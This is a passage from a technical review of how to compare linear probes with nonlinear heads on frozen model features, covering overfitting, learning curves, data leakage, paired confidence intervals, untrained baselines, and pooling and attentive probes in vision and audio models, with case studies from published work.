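| Mean difference | −0.013 | +0.022 |
| Comparisons in which the head scored higher | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
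| Training updates for the head, approximately | 160 | 3,900 |

Overfitting is a natural explanation for the negative differences. Each probe was trained on about 450 misconception items, roughly 20 per class, with features of between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's count, a linear probe could separate any class from the others in a training set of that size if the points were in general position. The nonlinear head's extra capacity was therefore not needed to fit the training data, and it could help on new data only if it led to a better rule.

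The opposite explanation is also possible, that the head lost on the smaller dataset because it had not trained for long enough. It trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, which comes to about 160 updates on the misconceptions and 3,900 on the concepts. Neither probe had its settings tuned, and the head had no early stopping, so the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

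The larger dataset has 27 times as many items as the smaller one, but only about 10 times as many distinct questions. Each of its 3,846 problems has four wrong options, and the four resulting items share a concept label. In the question-only condition, they also share an activation vector.

The twelve wins in twelve comparisons are not independent results, because the comparisons share the same questions. The scores also varied between cross-validation folds, with a standard deviation of up to 0.09 for misconceptions and 0.053 for concepts. Both figures exceed every difference between the probes. The difference could still be real, since a hard fold lowers both probes' scores together, but confirming this would require the difference within each fold, which the study does not report.

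### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out score against the number of training examples, using random subsets of one dataset and a fixed test set. Both probes need one because each measured score depends on the best score that family of probes can reach and on how much limited training data lowers it. Typically, the linear probe improves quickly and then levels off, while the nonlinear head starts lower and keeps improving for longer. If the head's best possible score is higher, the curves cross, and the gap is negative with fewer training examples than at the crossing and positive with more.

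The misconception study tested each of its two datasets at only one training size. Training both probes on 565 of the concept items would test whether size explains why the gap changes sign between the datasets. If the head fell below the linear probe there too, size would be enough to explain the contrast. Poor results are common with small samples. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports that perceptrons scored far below linear probes in several conditions with little data, and attributes this to overfitting.

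Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured unusually long curves, from 32 labels to a million. Their probes look for properties such as falsehood or harmful requests in language models' activations. The error is 1 minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For one of their two probe types, the curves approximately follow

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D₀ + D)

As labels are added, a probe's error falls from chance toward a floor, the error it approaches with unlimited labels. *D*₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, *D*₀ was 8,200 for a model with half a billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, the probe would have covered 11% of the distance from chance to the floor on the small model and 81% on the large one. If the gap between linear and nonlinear probes differs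 between two models at the same sample size, the difference may therefore reflect how fast the probes learn from each model.

Wu and Wei also found crossing curves. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their smaller probe reads one layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights, while their larger one reads every layer at every token and has 100,352. The smaller probe approached its floor with fewer labels, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful. Both probes compute linear scores, so crossing curves alone do not show that the better probe gained from being nonlinear.

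The slope at the right-hand end of the learning curve shows whether the gap has settled. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe's score on a control measure rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 to 852 items, so the probe was not yet close to its limit. If the nonlinear probe's accuracy is still rising and the linear probe's has leveled off, the measured gap is probably too small.

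### Measuring the gap

Both probes need the same tuning effort. The linear probe should be tried with several penalty strengths, and the head with several widths, penalties, learning rates and training lengths. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. If the head got 50 attempts and the linear probe got one, part of the gap would come from the extra tuning. Validation scores should also determine the choice of layer.

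Items that share a template, a speaker or a source document should all go in either the training data or the test data, because a flexible head may otherwise recognize the source instead of the property. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested this with several questions about each of a set of scientists. When the same people appeared in training and test data, a perceptron's AUROC was 0.904 on Llama, 0.867 on Mistral and 0.863 on Qwen. When each person's questions were kept together, it fell to 0.765, 0.681 and 0.713. A different detection method lost less than 0.03 in the matching comparisons. If a linear probe were as robust as that method, a random split would create a gap of more than ten points between the linear probe and the perceptron.

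Leakage can also lower a score. The examples in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) come in pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. When one example of a pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set, accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping changed AUROC by at most 0.003, but the researchers had to run both splits to find this out.

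A head's score also depends on its random starting weights, so the estimate should be the average over several seeds rather than the best score. Repeating the comparison at several widths, such as 8, 64 and 512 hidden units, with control labels at each width, gives a rough version of the curve in *Pareto Probing*. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave its control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. It repeated the controls with ten random shuffles, which shows how much control accuracy varies by chance.

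The gap between two probes should be judged by the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a perceptron gained 0.037 AUROC on average over a linear probe. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions, and the study concludes that the perceptron extracted no meaningful extra signal. But both probes are tested on the same questions and do poorly on many of the same ones, so their separate intervals can overlap even when one probe is reliably better.

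A paired interval removes this shared variation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computes one by drawing a new test set at random from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recording the difference between the two probes' scores on it. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Drawing whole questions instead of single answers accounts for the dependence between answers to the same question.

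Detecting a small gap takes more data than detecting a large one. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends running both probes on a small pilot sample, then calculating the training set size with half the difference between their results as the target error.

The size of a gap also depends on how much room the linear probe left for improvement. Dividing by its remaining error puts gaps on a common scale:

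share of remaining error = (head − linear probe) / (1 − linear probe)

For ELMo's default probes, the share is about 4% (0.1/2.8) for parts of speech and 30% (3.3/11.0) for parent words. If some labels are wrong or ambiguous, no probe can reach 100%, so the share understates how much of the achievable improvement the head made.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has 6,000 clips of bird calls, 20 from each of 300 recording sessions, and wants to know whether an audio model's features show which calls are alarms. The researcher trains a linear probe with default settings but tries 20 settings for a head with 1,000 hidden units. The test set has 1,200 clips. The gap is four points at first. Each row of the table keeps the corrections made in the rows above it.

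| Procedure (invented example) | Linear probe | Nonlinear head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, random split | 82.0% | 86.0% | +4.0 points |
| Twenty settings for each probe | 83.2% | 86.0% | +2.8 points |
| Whole sessions kept together | 81.5% | 83.1% | +1.6 points |
| Average of five seeds instead of the best | 81.5% | 82.5% | +1.0 point |

The new split lowered the head's accuracy more than the linear probe's because the head is much better at recognizing sessions by features such as background noise. To test this, the researcher gives every session a random control label and returns to the random split, where clips from one session appear in both training and test data. The linear probe predicts these labels with 66% accuracy and the head with 91%. The head's width matters little under the corrected procedure, since a head with 16 units scores 82.3%.

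To find the paired interval, the researcher counts the clips on which the probes disagree, using a seed whose score matches the average. The head alone is right on 60 clips and the linear probe alone on 48, so the gap is 12/1,200, or one point. With *b* = 60, *c* = 48 and *n* = 1,200, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.87 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to +2.7 points, so the data are compatible with no gap. Treating the two scores as independent would have given an interval almost twice as wide, from −2.1 to +4.1 points. Resampling whole sessions would probably widen the interval. The researcher would need about four times as many test clips to halve the interval's width. As a share of the linear probe's remaining error, the gap has fallen from 22% to 5%.

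## What a near-zero gap does and does not show

Both probes in the bird-call example reached about 82% accuracy, so the features carry some information about alarm calls. But similar scores alone cannot show whether the linear probe found all of that information or both probes missed the same part.

### Five causes of equal scores

A linear and a nonlinear probe can score the same because the label is linearly readable, because it is absent from the features, or because label errors cap both scores. The nonlinear probe may also have trained badly, or the label may depend on the features in a way that is too complex for it to learn. Further measurements can distinguish most of these causes.

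| Cause | Typical scores | Next measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable label | Both well above chance | Larger heads and more examples | No further gain, with few errors in the labels |
| Absent label | Both at chance | Feature vectors of inputs that differ in the label | Identical vectors for different labels |
| Errors in the labels | Both level off at the same score below 100% | Careful relabelling of test examples | Both scores rise, or a gap appears |
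| Badly trained head | Head level with the linear probe or below it | The head's training score | Low if undertrained, high if overfitted |
| Structure too complex for the head | Both at chance or at the same partial score | Larger heads and more examples | The score rises |

Absence of label information is the hardest of these to establish. If a larger probe succeeds, the information was present, but a failure may only mean that the structure is too complex for that probe too. Comparing feature vectors avoids this problem, because no probe can distinguish two inputs with identical vectors.

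Random errors in the labels shrink a gap but do not hide it. If a fraction *η* of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a probe whose true accuracy is *a* will score

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)a

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect probe scores 90%, and a true gap of 10 points becomes 8.

Labelling errors concentrated on hard examples can hide a gap completely. Suppose annotators label 900 easy photographs correctly and guess on 100 hard ones. A linear probe classifies all the easy photographs and half of the hard ones correctly, while a nonlinear probe classifies all 1,000 correctly. Both agree with the annotators on about 950 photographs, so both score about 95%. With careful relabelling, the linear probe would still score 95%, but the nonlinear probe would score 100%.

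A researcher can check whether the nonlinear probe is able to detect nonlinear structure by training it on a label that requires a nonlinear function to predict, such as the exclusive-or of two labels that the linear probe already predicts well. If the nonlinear probe can't learn this label from the same number of examples, a near-zero gap on the real label is only weak evidence that the representation lacks nonlinear structure relevant to that label.

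*Refit the Probe* contains a partial check of this kind. At the layers the paper focused on, a head with 256 hidden units gained at most 0.75 points over the linear probe. The paper presents this as a sign that there was no substantial hidden nonlinear structure. The same kind of head gained about 6 points at an early layer of a network trained on nested brackets, so it could find nonlinear structure in similar features. The paper also shows how a poor fit can lower a score, since too strong a weight penalty cut the linear probe's accuracy on one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

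A gap can also be small but consistent. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, the nonlinear head always scored higher than the linear probe, but the gain was small compared with how far the linear probe scored above chance. The paper therefore calls the information about concepts "largely linearly accessible."

### What the input and an untrained backbone already provide

Even when both probes score well and the gap is truly zero, training may not have made the labels linearly separable. They may already have been separable in the raw input, or the architecture alone may have made them so. To find out, researchers need to run both probes on the raw input and on an untrained backbone with the same architecture. In the invented example below, the trained backbone has a gap of zero for all four labels on photographs of birds.

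| Label (invented example) | Raw pixels, linear / head | Untrained backbone, linear / head | Trained backbone, linear / head | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night | 94% / 94% | 94% / 94% | 95% / 95% | The input was already separable |
| Perched or flying | 56% / 62% | 58% / 63% | 92% / 92% | Training rearranged the classes |
| Plain or striped background | 51% / 70% | 86% / 87% | 87% / 87% | The architecture rearranged the classes |
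| Bright or dark dot in one corner | 99% / 99% | 90% / 91% | 51% / 51% | Training removed the label or hid it from both probes |

The stripes can be anywhere in the photograph, so no single pixel shows whether they are there. Random filters followed by ReLU and averaging can still respond to edges in any position. For "perched or flying", the trained backbone adds no information about the photograph, but it does the part of the computation that a small head on the pixels cannot.

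The probes on raw pixels need their own tuning. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so by Cover's count a linear probe on such images can fit arbitrary labels on far more examples than a linear probe on a few hundred features.

Untrained networks often do well on real data. *Bombadil* (2026), which presents a model of electrical signals in plants, found that frozen random weights gave usable features, and attributed this to the built-in effects of convolution and pooling. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) notes that a Transformer with random weights still places similar protein sequences close together. The paper used a randomized copy of the protein model ESM-2 to measure how well a probe could do from that similarity alone, and random vectors as a second, weaker control.

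In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), probes predicted which research site had produced a brain scan. They scored 0.956 on features from an untrained network, 0.948 after the same architecture was pretrained on brain scans, and 0.926 after it was pretrained on CT scans. Because the probes could predict the site without pretraining, a high score on the pretrained features would not show that pretraining had produced the site signal.

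Results in other fields are mixed. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that pretraining added 2.58 points of accuracy on average across 183 comparisons, but the untrained network did better in 53 of them. By contrast, *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) tested 78 labels for parts of molecules and found that most pretrained models clearly outperformed their untrained counterparts.

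An untrained baseline needs several random draws. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain-wave recordings, two draws of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. With only one draw, chance could therefore change the conclusion about a small gain from pretraining.

The raw input can also reveal a loss. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?*, generate artificial images from two overlapping clouds of random pixel values. The best possible classifier for these images is linear, and its accuracy is known in advance:

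accuracy = Φ(s)

Here *s* is half the distance between the clouds' centres, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(*s*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *s*. Ko and colleagues then pass the images through a pretrained network and measure how well a linear classifier separates the features. They argue that if accuracy drops from 90% on the input to 60% on the features, the network has an intrinsic deficiency. That drop would be equivalent to moving the clouds closer together, from *s* = 1.28 to *s* = 0.25.

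Because the classifier is linear, a fall to 60% accuracy would show only that the label had become harder to decode linearly. If a nonlinear classifier also scored 60%, that would be better evidence that the network had lost information about the label.

### A protein model at chance

Raju diagnosed ProtMamba's features as uninformative in a test where probes classified proteins as human or *E. coli* from their first 50 amino acids, with random amino acids added to reach a chosen length. Raju compared logistic regression with two perceptrons, which had two and three hidden layers. The table gives the better perceptron's accuracy, with gaps calculated before rounding.

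| Sequence length | ProtMamba, linear | ProtMamba, best head | Gap | OpenFold, linear | OpenFold, best head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.505 | +0.008 | 0.843 | 0.863 | +0.020 |
| 200 | 0.495 | 0.505 | +0.010 | 0.820 | 0.835 | +0.015 |
| 400 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.780 | 0.833 | +0.053 |
| 800 | 0.498 | 0.500 | +0.003 | 0.773 | 0.750 | −0.023 |

OpenFold's gap changes sign even though the proteins and their 50 informative amino acids are the same in every row. The largest gap, 0.053, amounts to about 21 of the 400 sequences, and the negative one to about 9. Reporting the better of two heads also raises the gap. Each head trained on only about 270 sequences, because the rest were set aside for testing and early stopping. Raju found no statistically reliable difference in how fast the linear probe and the perceptron declined with length. The results therefore do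 not establish that OpenFold's encoding becomes more curved at length 400.

ProtMamba's scores are at chance for every probe and length. Raju also estimated the mutual information between the features and a set of protein properties that included species and amino-acid frequencies. The estimator overfits small samples, so it gave 2.66 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for random vectors, which have no mutual information with the proteins. Its estimate for ProtMamba was 1.2 to 1.3 nats lower. Mutual information cannot be negative, so ProtMamba's features cannot have less of it than random vectors do, and the lower estimate shows only that the estimator overfitted less on those features.

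ProtMamba's reported perplexity also suggests that the network was run incorrectly. Raju calls the figure, 40.1, reasonable. Perplexity is the effective number of equally likely options for the next item in a sequence, so guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give 20. If the reported figure has its usual meaning, the network predicted amino acids less well than uniform guessing would.

Two baselines would help separate these explanations, one probing the counts of the 20 amino acids in the same 50 positions and the other probing an untrained ProtMamba. If either baseline predicted the species well while probes on the trained network's features stayed at chance, then training had removed the information or the extraction had failed. The existing probes' scores are good evidence that they cannot predict the species from the extracted vectors, but weak evidence that ProtMamba encodes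 nothing about it.

### Spatial relations in CLIP's captions

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, turns each caption into a single summary vector. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether that vector identifies a spatial relation such as "on" or "beneath". Their captions had up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table". They trained probes on the original captions, then changed one relation in each held-out caption and tested whether the probes predicted the new one. Their metric is called evaluation-invariant concept stability, or EICS:

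EICS = share of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new label − 1 / number of classes

With 16 relations, chance accuracy is 6.25%, so EICS is zero at chance and can reach at most 0.938. The bag-of-words baseline uses only word counts, so it ignores word order.

| Features | Linear probe | Perceptron | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's last layer | +0.066 | +0.086 | +0.020 |
| Bag of words | +0.359 | +0.218 | −0.141 |

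The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes on CLIP's features is about 5 of the 242 test captions. Both probes are far less accurate than the raw-input baseline, a linear probe on the caption's bag of words.

The perceptron was a weak test, however. It trained on about 1,200 captions, and on the word counts it did much worse than the linear probe, so its failure on CLIP's last layer could also come from limited data. It did detect nonlinear structure on an early layer of CLIP, where it scored +0.214, compared with +0.045 for the linear probe.

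The captions also limited the scores, because a five-sentence caption can mention several relations but is labeled with only one. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the linear probe on the bag of words reached the maximum of +0.938, and the one on CLIP's summary rose to +0.487. Much of the original failure therefore came from having to pick out one relation among several sentences, though CLIP's summary still kept only about half of the signal in the words.

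Some information about the relation clearly survives in the summary vector, because changing the relation altered the vector, although the old and new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. At the position of the relation word, a linear probe scored +0.930. Pooling the caption into one vector makes the relation much harder to recover, but Garg and Shani acknowledge that a near-zero EICS does not rule out nonlinear encoding. Their results are strong evidence that simple probes cannot reliably recover the relation from the summary vector, but much weaker evidence that the vector does not encode it.

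### Intense cyclones

Equal average scores can also hide a failure on one part of the data. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) introduced TC-Bench, a benchmark of infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones. They trained probes on image models' frozen features to predict each storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They called storms below 980 hectopascals intense and the rest moderate.

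The table gives the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of pressure, so lower is better. DINOv3 is pretrained on still images and V-JEPA2 on video.

| Features and probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, perceptron | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3, small Transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| V-JEPA2, linear probe | 0.235 | 0.334 |

The linear probe also did worse on intense storms, and neither nonlinear head removed the difference. The Transformer had a lower error than the perceptron on moderate storms but a slightly higher one on intense storms. An average over all storms would have made the Transformer look better without showing that it was better only on moderate ones.

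Yao and colleagues trained a network directly on the pixels to check that the images still contained the information about pressure. Its mean error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than that of either probe on DINOv3's features. The comparison is approximate, because the pixel network's error is scaled by the spread of pressures in its own test set. Still, the result suggests that the images contain information about pressure that the probes did not recover from DINOv3's features.

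Yao and colleagues also found that DINOv3's features for intense storms were closer together and varied in fewer directions. Unrelated variation can more easily obscure the small differences between closely spaced features, but close spacing alone does not destroy information, since a linear probe can magnify those differences with larger weights.

The errors do not show how much information about pressure remains within the intense group. An error of 1.0 is meant to represent always guessing the overall average, but a probe could score below 1.0 just by recognizing that a storm is intense and guessing the average pressure of intense storms. The right baseline is the error from guessing that intense-storm average.

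V-JEPA2's lower error shows that frozen features can support better predictions for intense storms, although V-JEPA2 received several frames as input. Yao and colleagues do not rule out that nonlinear probes could recover useful physical information. Their evidence suggests that DINOv3 represents differences between intense storms poorly, but it does not show that DINOv3 discards them.

### Classes that networks were meant to forget

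Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forgotten class can still be identified from the network's features. They compared each unlearned network with one retrained from scratch without that class. This baseline is essential because a network's features can distinguish images of a class from other images even if the network never trained on that class.

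The table gives the accuracy of probes that separate the forgotten class from the others in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last two columns show this accuracy minus the retrained network's accuracy for the same kind of probe.

| Network | Linear probe | Perceptron | Gap | Excess over retrained, linear | Excess over retrained, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 83.3% | 86.7% | +3.4 points | – | – |
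| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 93.5% | +3.3 points | +6.9 points | +6.8 points |
| Boundary unlearning | 88.1% | 87.1% | −1.0 point | +4.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Target method | 79.4% | 74.3% | −5.1 points | −3.9 points | −12.4 points |

Fine-tuning continues training on the remaining classes, boundary unlearning shifts the network's decision boundaries, and "Target" is the study's name for a recently published method. With the perceptron, boundary unlearning looks almost as successful as retraining, but with the linear probe it leaves an excess of 4.8 points. The linear result alone shows that the unlearned network's features still separate the class better than the retrained network's do.

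A perceptron with 128 hidden units can copy any linear probe for a yes-or-no label, so when it scores lower than the linear probe, the cause is probably fitting error. Across all seven datasets and four networks, the perceptron scored higher in 8 comparisons, tied in 2 and scored lower in 18. This suggests that it was often badly fitted, so it could have missed nonlinear structure in any of the networks. Yu and colleagues therefore can't conclude from boundary unlearning's negative gap that the remaining structure is mainly linear, or from the lower perceptron scores that the Target method leaves no meaningful nonlinear structure.

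The probes came closest to chance (50%) on the Target method's features for ModelNet, another of the image datasets, where the linear probe scored 50.9% and the perceptron 49.9%. But the network's accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep had fallen to 11.8%, compared with 82.3% after retraining. The method had damaged the features for every class, so the probes' low scores are not evidence that it had selectively removed one class.

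## How pretraining objective and pooling change the gap in vision and audio models

CLIP's caption summaries showed how much a probe's score can depend on pooling. The same problem arises in most vision and audio Transformers because they produce one vector for each patch of a photograph or spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time). The pretraining objective also affects how much the pooled vector reveals about a label.

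### What each pretraining objective does to the pooled vector

A masked autoencoder is trained to fill in missing parts of its input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided each photograph into 196 patches and hid 147 at random. The backbone turned the 49 visible patches into vectors, and a smaller network, the decoder, used those vectors to predict the pixels of the hidden patches. Training reduced the squared error of these predictions. After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder and gave the backbone whole photographs.

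This loss doesn't compare photographs with each other or require a single vector to summarize each one. Two photographs of dogs can have very different average vectors as long as the patch vectors help the decoder. The last layers of an autoencoder also tend to specialize in reconstruction. He and colleagues gave the decoder eight layers instead of one so that it could do more of the reconstruction, and the linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. Accuracy after fine-tuning, which continues training all the backbone's weights with labels, rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

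Contrastive learning works on whole images. The backbone receives two random crops of the same photograph, and training pulls their pooled vectors together while pushing them away from the vectors of other photographs. For a crop with vector *z*, whose partner has vector *z*⁺, a common loss is

−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·z′/τ)]

The sum runs over the partner and the crops from other photographs, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. The loss is the cross-entropy of a softmax classifier that identifies the partner, using the vectors of the crops in the sum as its weights. A linear probe computes the same kind of dot product, so contrastive training favours vectors that suit a linear probe. The match is approximate because many contrastive models compute the loss after a few extra layers that researchers later remove.

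The loss uses no class labels and pushes photographs of two different dogs apart. Classes still tend to separate because the backbone has to discard what differs between crops of the same photograph, such as position, scale and often colour, and keep what the crops share. Much of that shared content is common to photographs of different dogs.

In self-distillation, the method behind the DINO models, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The training loss also acts on a vector for the whole image, but it does not push images apart as directly. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, point out that the loss compares probability distributions computed from the vectors. Two distributions can differ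 greatly without the vectors being far apart.

### "Strong but non-linear" features

Linear probing made contrastive models look better than masked autoencoders, which He and colleagues argued was misleading. Their masked autoencoder had a lower linear score than MoCo v3, a contrastive model of the same size, but it scored higher once they retrained even one of the backbone's 24 Transformer blocks. Each block has an attention step, which lets patches exchange information, followed by a perceptron, which processes each patch's vector separately.

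Retraining only the perceptron in the last block raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%, and retraining the whole block raised it to 81.0%. With four retrained blocks, the autoencoder was 2.6 points more accurate than MoCo v3. He and colleagues concluded that linear probing overlooks features that are "strong but non-linear".

They describe retraining the perceptron as essentially fine-tuning a nonlinear head. But neither result measures the gap, because retraining part of a block changes the features. The retrained perceptron starts from pretrained weights and receives activations from before the backbone's final step, so it may undo some of the backbone's specialization in reconstruction. Retraining the attention step also changes how patches exchange information, which no head on a single pooled vector can do.

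Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Growing to See*. They mainly study backbones that gain layers during pretraining, but they include ordinary masked autoencoders of two sizes. They joined the average patch vector to the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches, and trained a linear probe and two nonlinear heads on the result. All three had the same learning-rate search and number of training steps. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, and the gap is calculated using the two-layer head.

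| Backbone and pretraining steps | Linear probe | Two-layer head | Three-layer head | Gap | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 50,000 | 60.28 | 61.71 | 62.01 | +1.43 | 82.24 |
| Large, 500,000 | 75.18 | 75.41 | 74.81 | +0.23 | 85.71 |
| Huge, 50,000 | 66.39 | 66.88 | 66.31 | +0.49 | 84.64 |
| Huge, 500,000 | 75.12 | 74.38 | 73.82 | −0.74 | 86.79 |

For the large backbone after 500,000 steps, the two-layer head gained 0.23 points over the linear probe, while fine-tuning gained 10.53. No head beat its linear probe by more than 1.73 points, even on the backbones that grew during pretraining. These results therefore give little support to the idea that masked autoencoders encode much class information nonlinearly in the pooled vector.

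They do not rule it out, though. Both heads were wide enough to reproduce any linear probe for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their lower scores on the huge backbone probably reflect fitting error. Each score also comes from a single run. Better-tuned heads might gain a few points, but fine-tuning's advantage could also come from changes to the features or from patch-level information that pooling had removed.

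### What averaging hid in Bird-MAE

Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) show how much a pooled vector can leave out in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* They pretrained masked autoencoders, called Bird-MAE, on spectrograms of bird recordings. The model divides a five-second clip into 256 patches, each covering about a sixth of a second and one of eight frequency bands. In the main comparison, probes had to detect which of 21 species from the High Sierra Nevada were calling.

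The score is mean average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks clips with a given species above clips without it, averaged over the species. The table gives the large model's results as percentages.

| Method | Input to the probe | Trainable weights in the probe | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average patch vector | 21,000 | 13.29 |
| Perceptron | Average patch vector | 535,000 | 15.22 |
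| Attentive probe | All patch vectors | 2.1 million | 47.81 |
| Prototype probe | All patch vectors | 430,000 | 49.97 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | 55.28 |

On the average vector, the gap is about two points. (Another table in the paper gives the linear score as 12.44, so the gap could be nearly a point larger.) The two probes that received the separate patch vectors scored more than 30 points higher with the same frozen backbone, so the features contain more information about species than the low scores on the average vector suggest. Extra capacity can't explain the difference, since the perceptron has more trainable weights than the prototype probe.

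The likely reason is that a bird call fills only a few patches. Suppose a call changes four of the 256 patch vectors by δ. The average then changes by 4δ/256, or about 1.6% of δ. Wind that blows through the whole clip changes all 256 vectors, so averaging doesn't shrink its effect. A linear probe can give the call's small effect a large weight, but that also amplifies any background noise in the same direction.

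Averaging can also remove information completely. If a feature has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the four patches of one clip and 0.25 in every patch of another, both averages are 0.25, and no head, however large, can use that number to tell the clips apart. A probe that takes the highest value instead gets 1 for the first clip and 0.25 for the second.

The prototype probe learns 20 vectors for each species, called prototypes, and computes the cosine similarity between each prototype and every patch in the clip. It keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype. The species' score is a weighted sum of these 20 maxima, with non-negative weights, so one closely matching patch can raise the score wherever it is in the clip.

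Averaging lowered the score much less when Rauch and colleagues fine-tuned the whole backbone, which scored 53.15 with averaging and 55.28 with prototypes. Fine-tuning can change the patch vectors so that evidence of a call remains after averaging, but masked reconstruction does not train the backbone to produce such vectors.

The researchers tuned their settings on the Sierra Nevada task, which may have inflated its scores, but the pattern held on the other seven tasks. On the Powdermill recordings, for example, the large model scored 16.20 with a linear probe and 51.73 with prototypes.

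For SimCLR, a contrastive model also pretrained on bird recordings, the linear probe scored 17.29 on the Sierra Nevada task, higher than for Bird-MAE, but prototypes raised this only to 18.00. Prototypes scored lower than the linear probe on six of the eight tasks. The two backbones differ in architecture and training data as well as objective, so the comparison does not show that the objective alone caused the difference.

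### Attentive probing and its cost

An attentive probe replaces the plain average with a weighted average and learns the weights from labelled examples. In its simplest form, it learns one vector *u*, called a query, and gives patch *i*, with vector *xᵢ*, the weight

aᵢ = exp(u·xᵢ) / Σ exp(u·xⱼ)

The pooled vector is Σ aᵢxᵢ, and a linear classifier predicts the label from it. If *u* is zero, every patch has the same weight, so the pooled vector is an ordinary average. A probe with several queries computes several weighted averages and concatenates them before classifying.

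An attentive probe's pooling weights depend on the features, so the pooled vector is a nonlinear function of the patch vectors even though the classifier is linear. The probe also receives the patch vectors separately, whereas a linear probe on the average receives only their mean. The difference in accuracy between the two therefore combines the effect of keeping the patches separate with the effect of adding a nonlinear step, so it does not measure the gap between linear and nonlinear probes on the same input.

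*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) separates some of these effects for a base-size masked autoencoder. Averaging the patch vectors gave 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Pooling them with a single learned query, which adds only 768 weights, raised accuracy to 71.7%. Twelve queries gave 72.1%, and adding a learned matrix that transforms the patch vectors before pooling raised this to 75.1%.

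Adding a matrix of the same kind to plain averaging raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. The probe is still linear with the extra matrix, so the gain probably came from how the probe trained. This 1.3-point gain is about as large as the biggest gaps that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured on masked autoencoders.

For features with *D* dimensions, the usual attentive probe has about 2*D*² more weights than a linear probe. *Attention, Please!* proposes learning the queries directly in the feature space, which makes one of the matrices unnecessary. With 12 queries, this reduced the number of trainable weights from 1.95 million to 1.36 million without changing the accuracy. An attentive probe with just over 200,000 weights was 70.3% accurate, compared with 67.7% for a linear probe on the class token, which has about 0.8 million weights.

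Storage can be a larger burden. Saving frozen features to disk takes one vector per photograph for a linear probe, but all 196 patch vectors for an attentive probe on the same backbone.

### Which backbones gain from attentive probes

Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, ran linear and nonlinear probes on base-size backbones pretrained on ImageNet. One of the backbones, I-JEPA, learns to predict a teacher network's vectors for hidden image patches instead of their pixels. The second set of labels comes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species. Accuracies are in percent and gains in percentage points.

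| Backbone | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | Gain | iNaturalist, linear | iNaturalist, attentive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 67.2 | 76.0 | +8.8 | 43.3 | 70.7 | +27.4 |
| I-JEPA | 67.0 | 72.4 | +5.4 | 41.4 | 63.0 | +21.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.2 | 77.3 | +1.1 | 57.3 | 68.4 | +11.1 |
| DINO | 77.5 | 77.7 | +0.2 | 63.7 | 70.1 | +6.4 |

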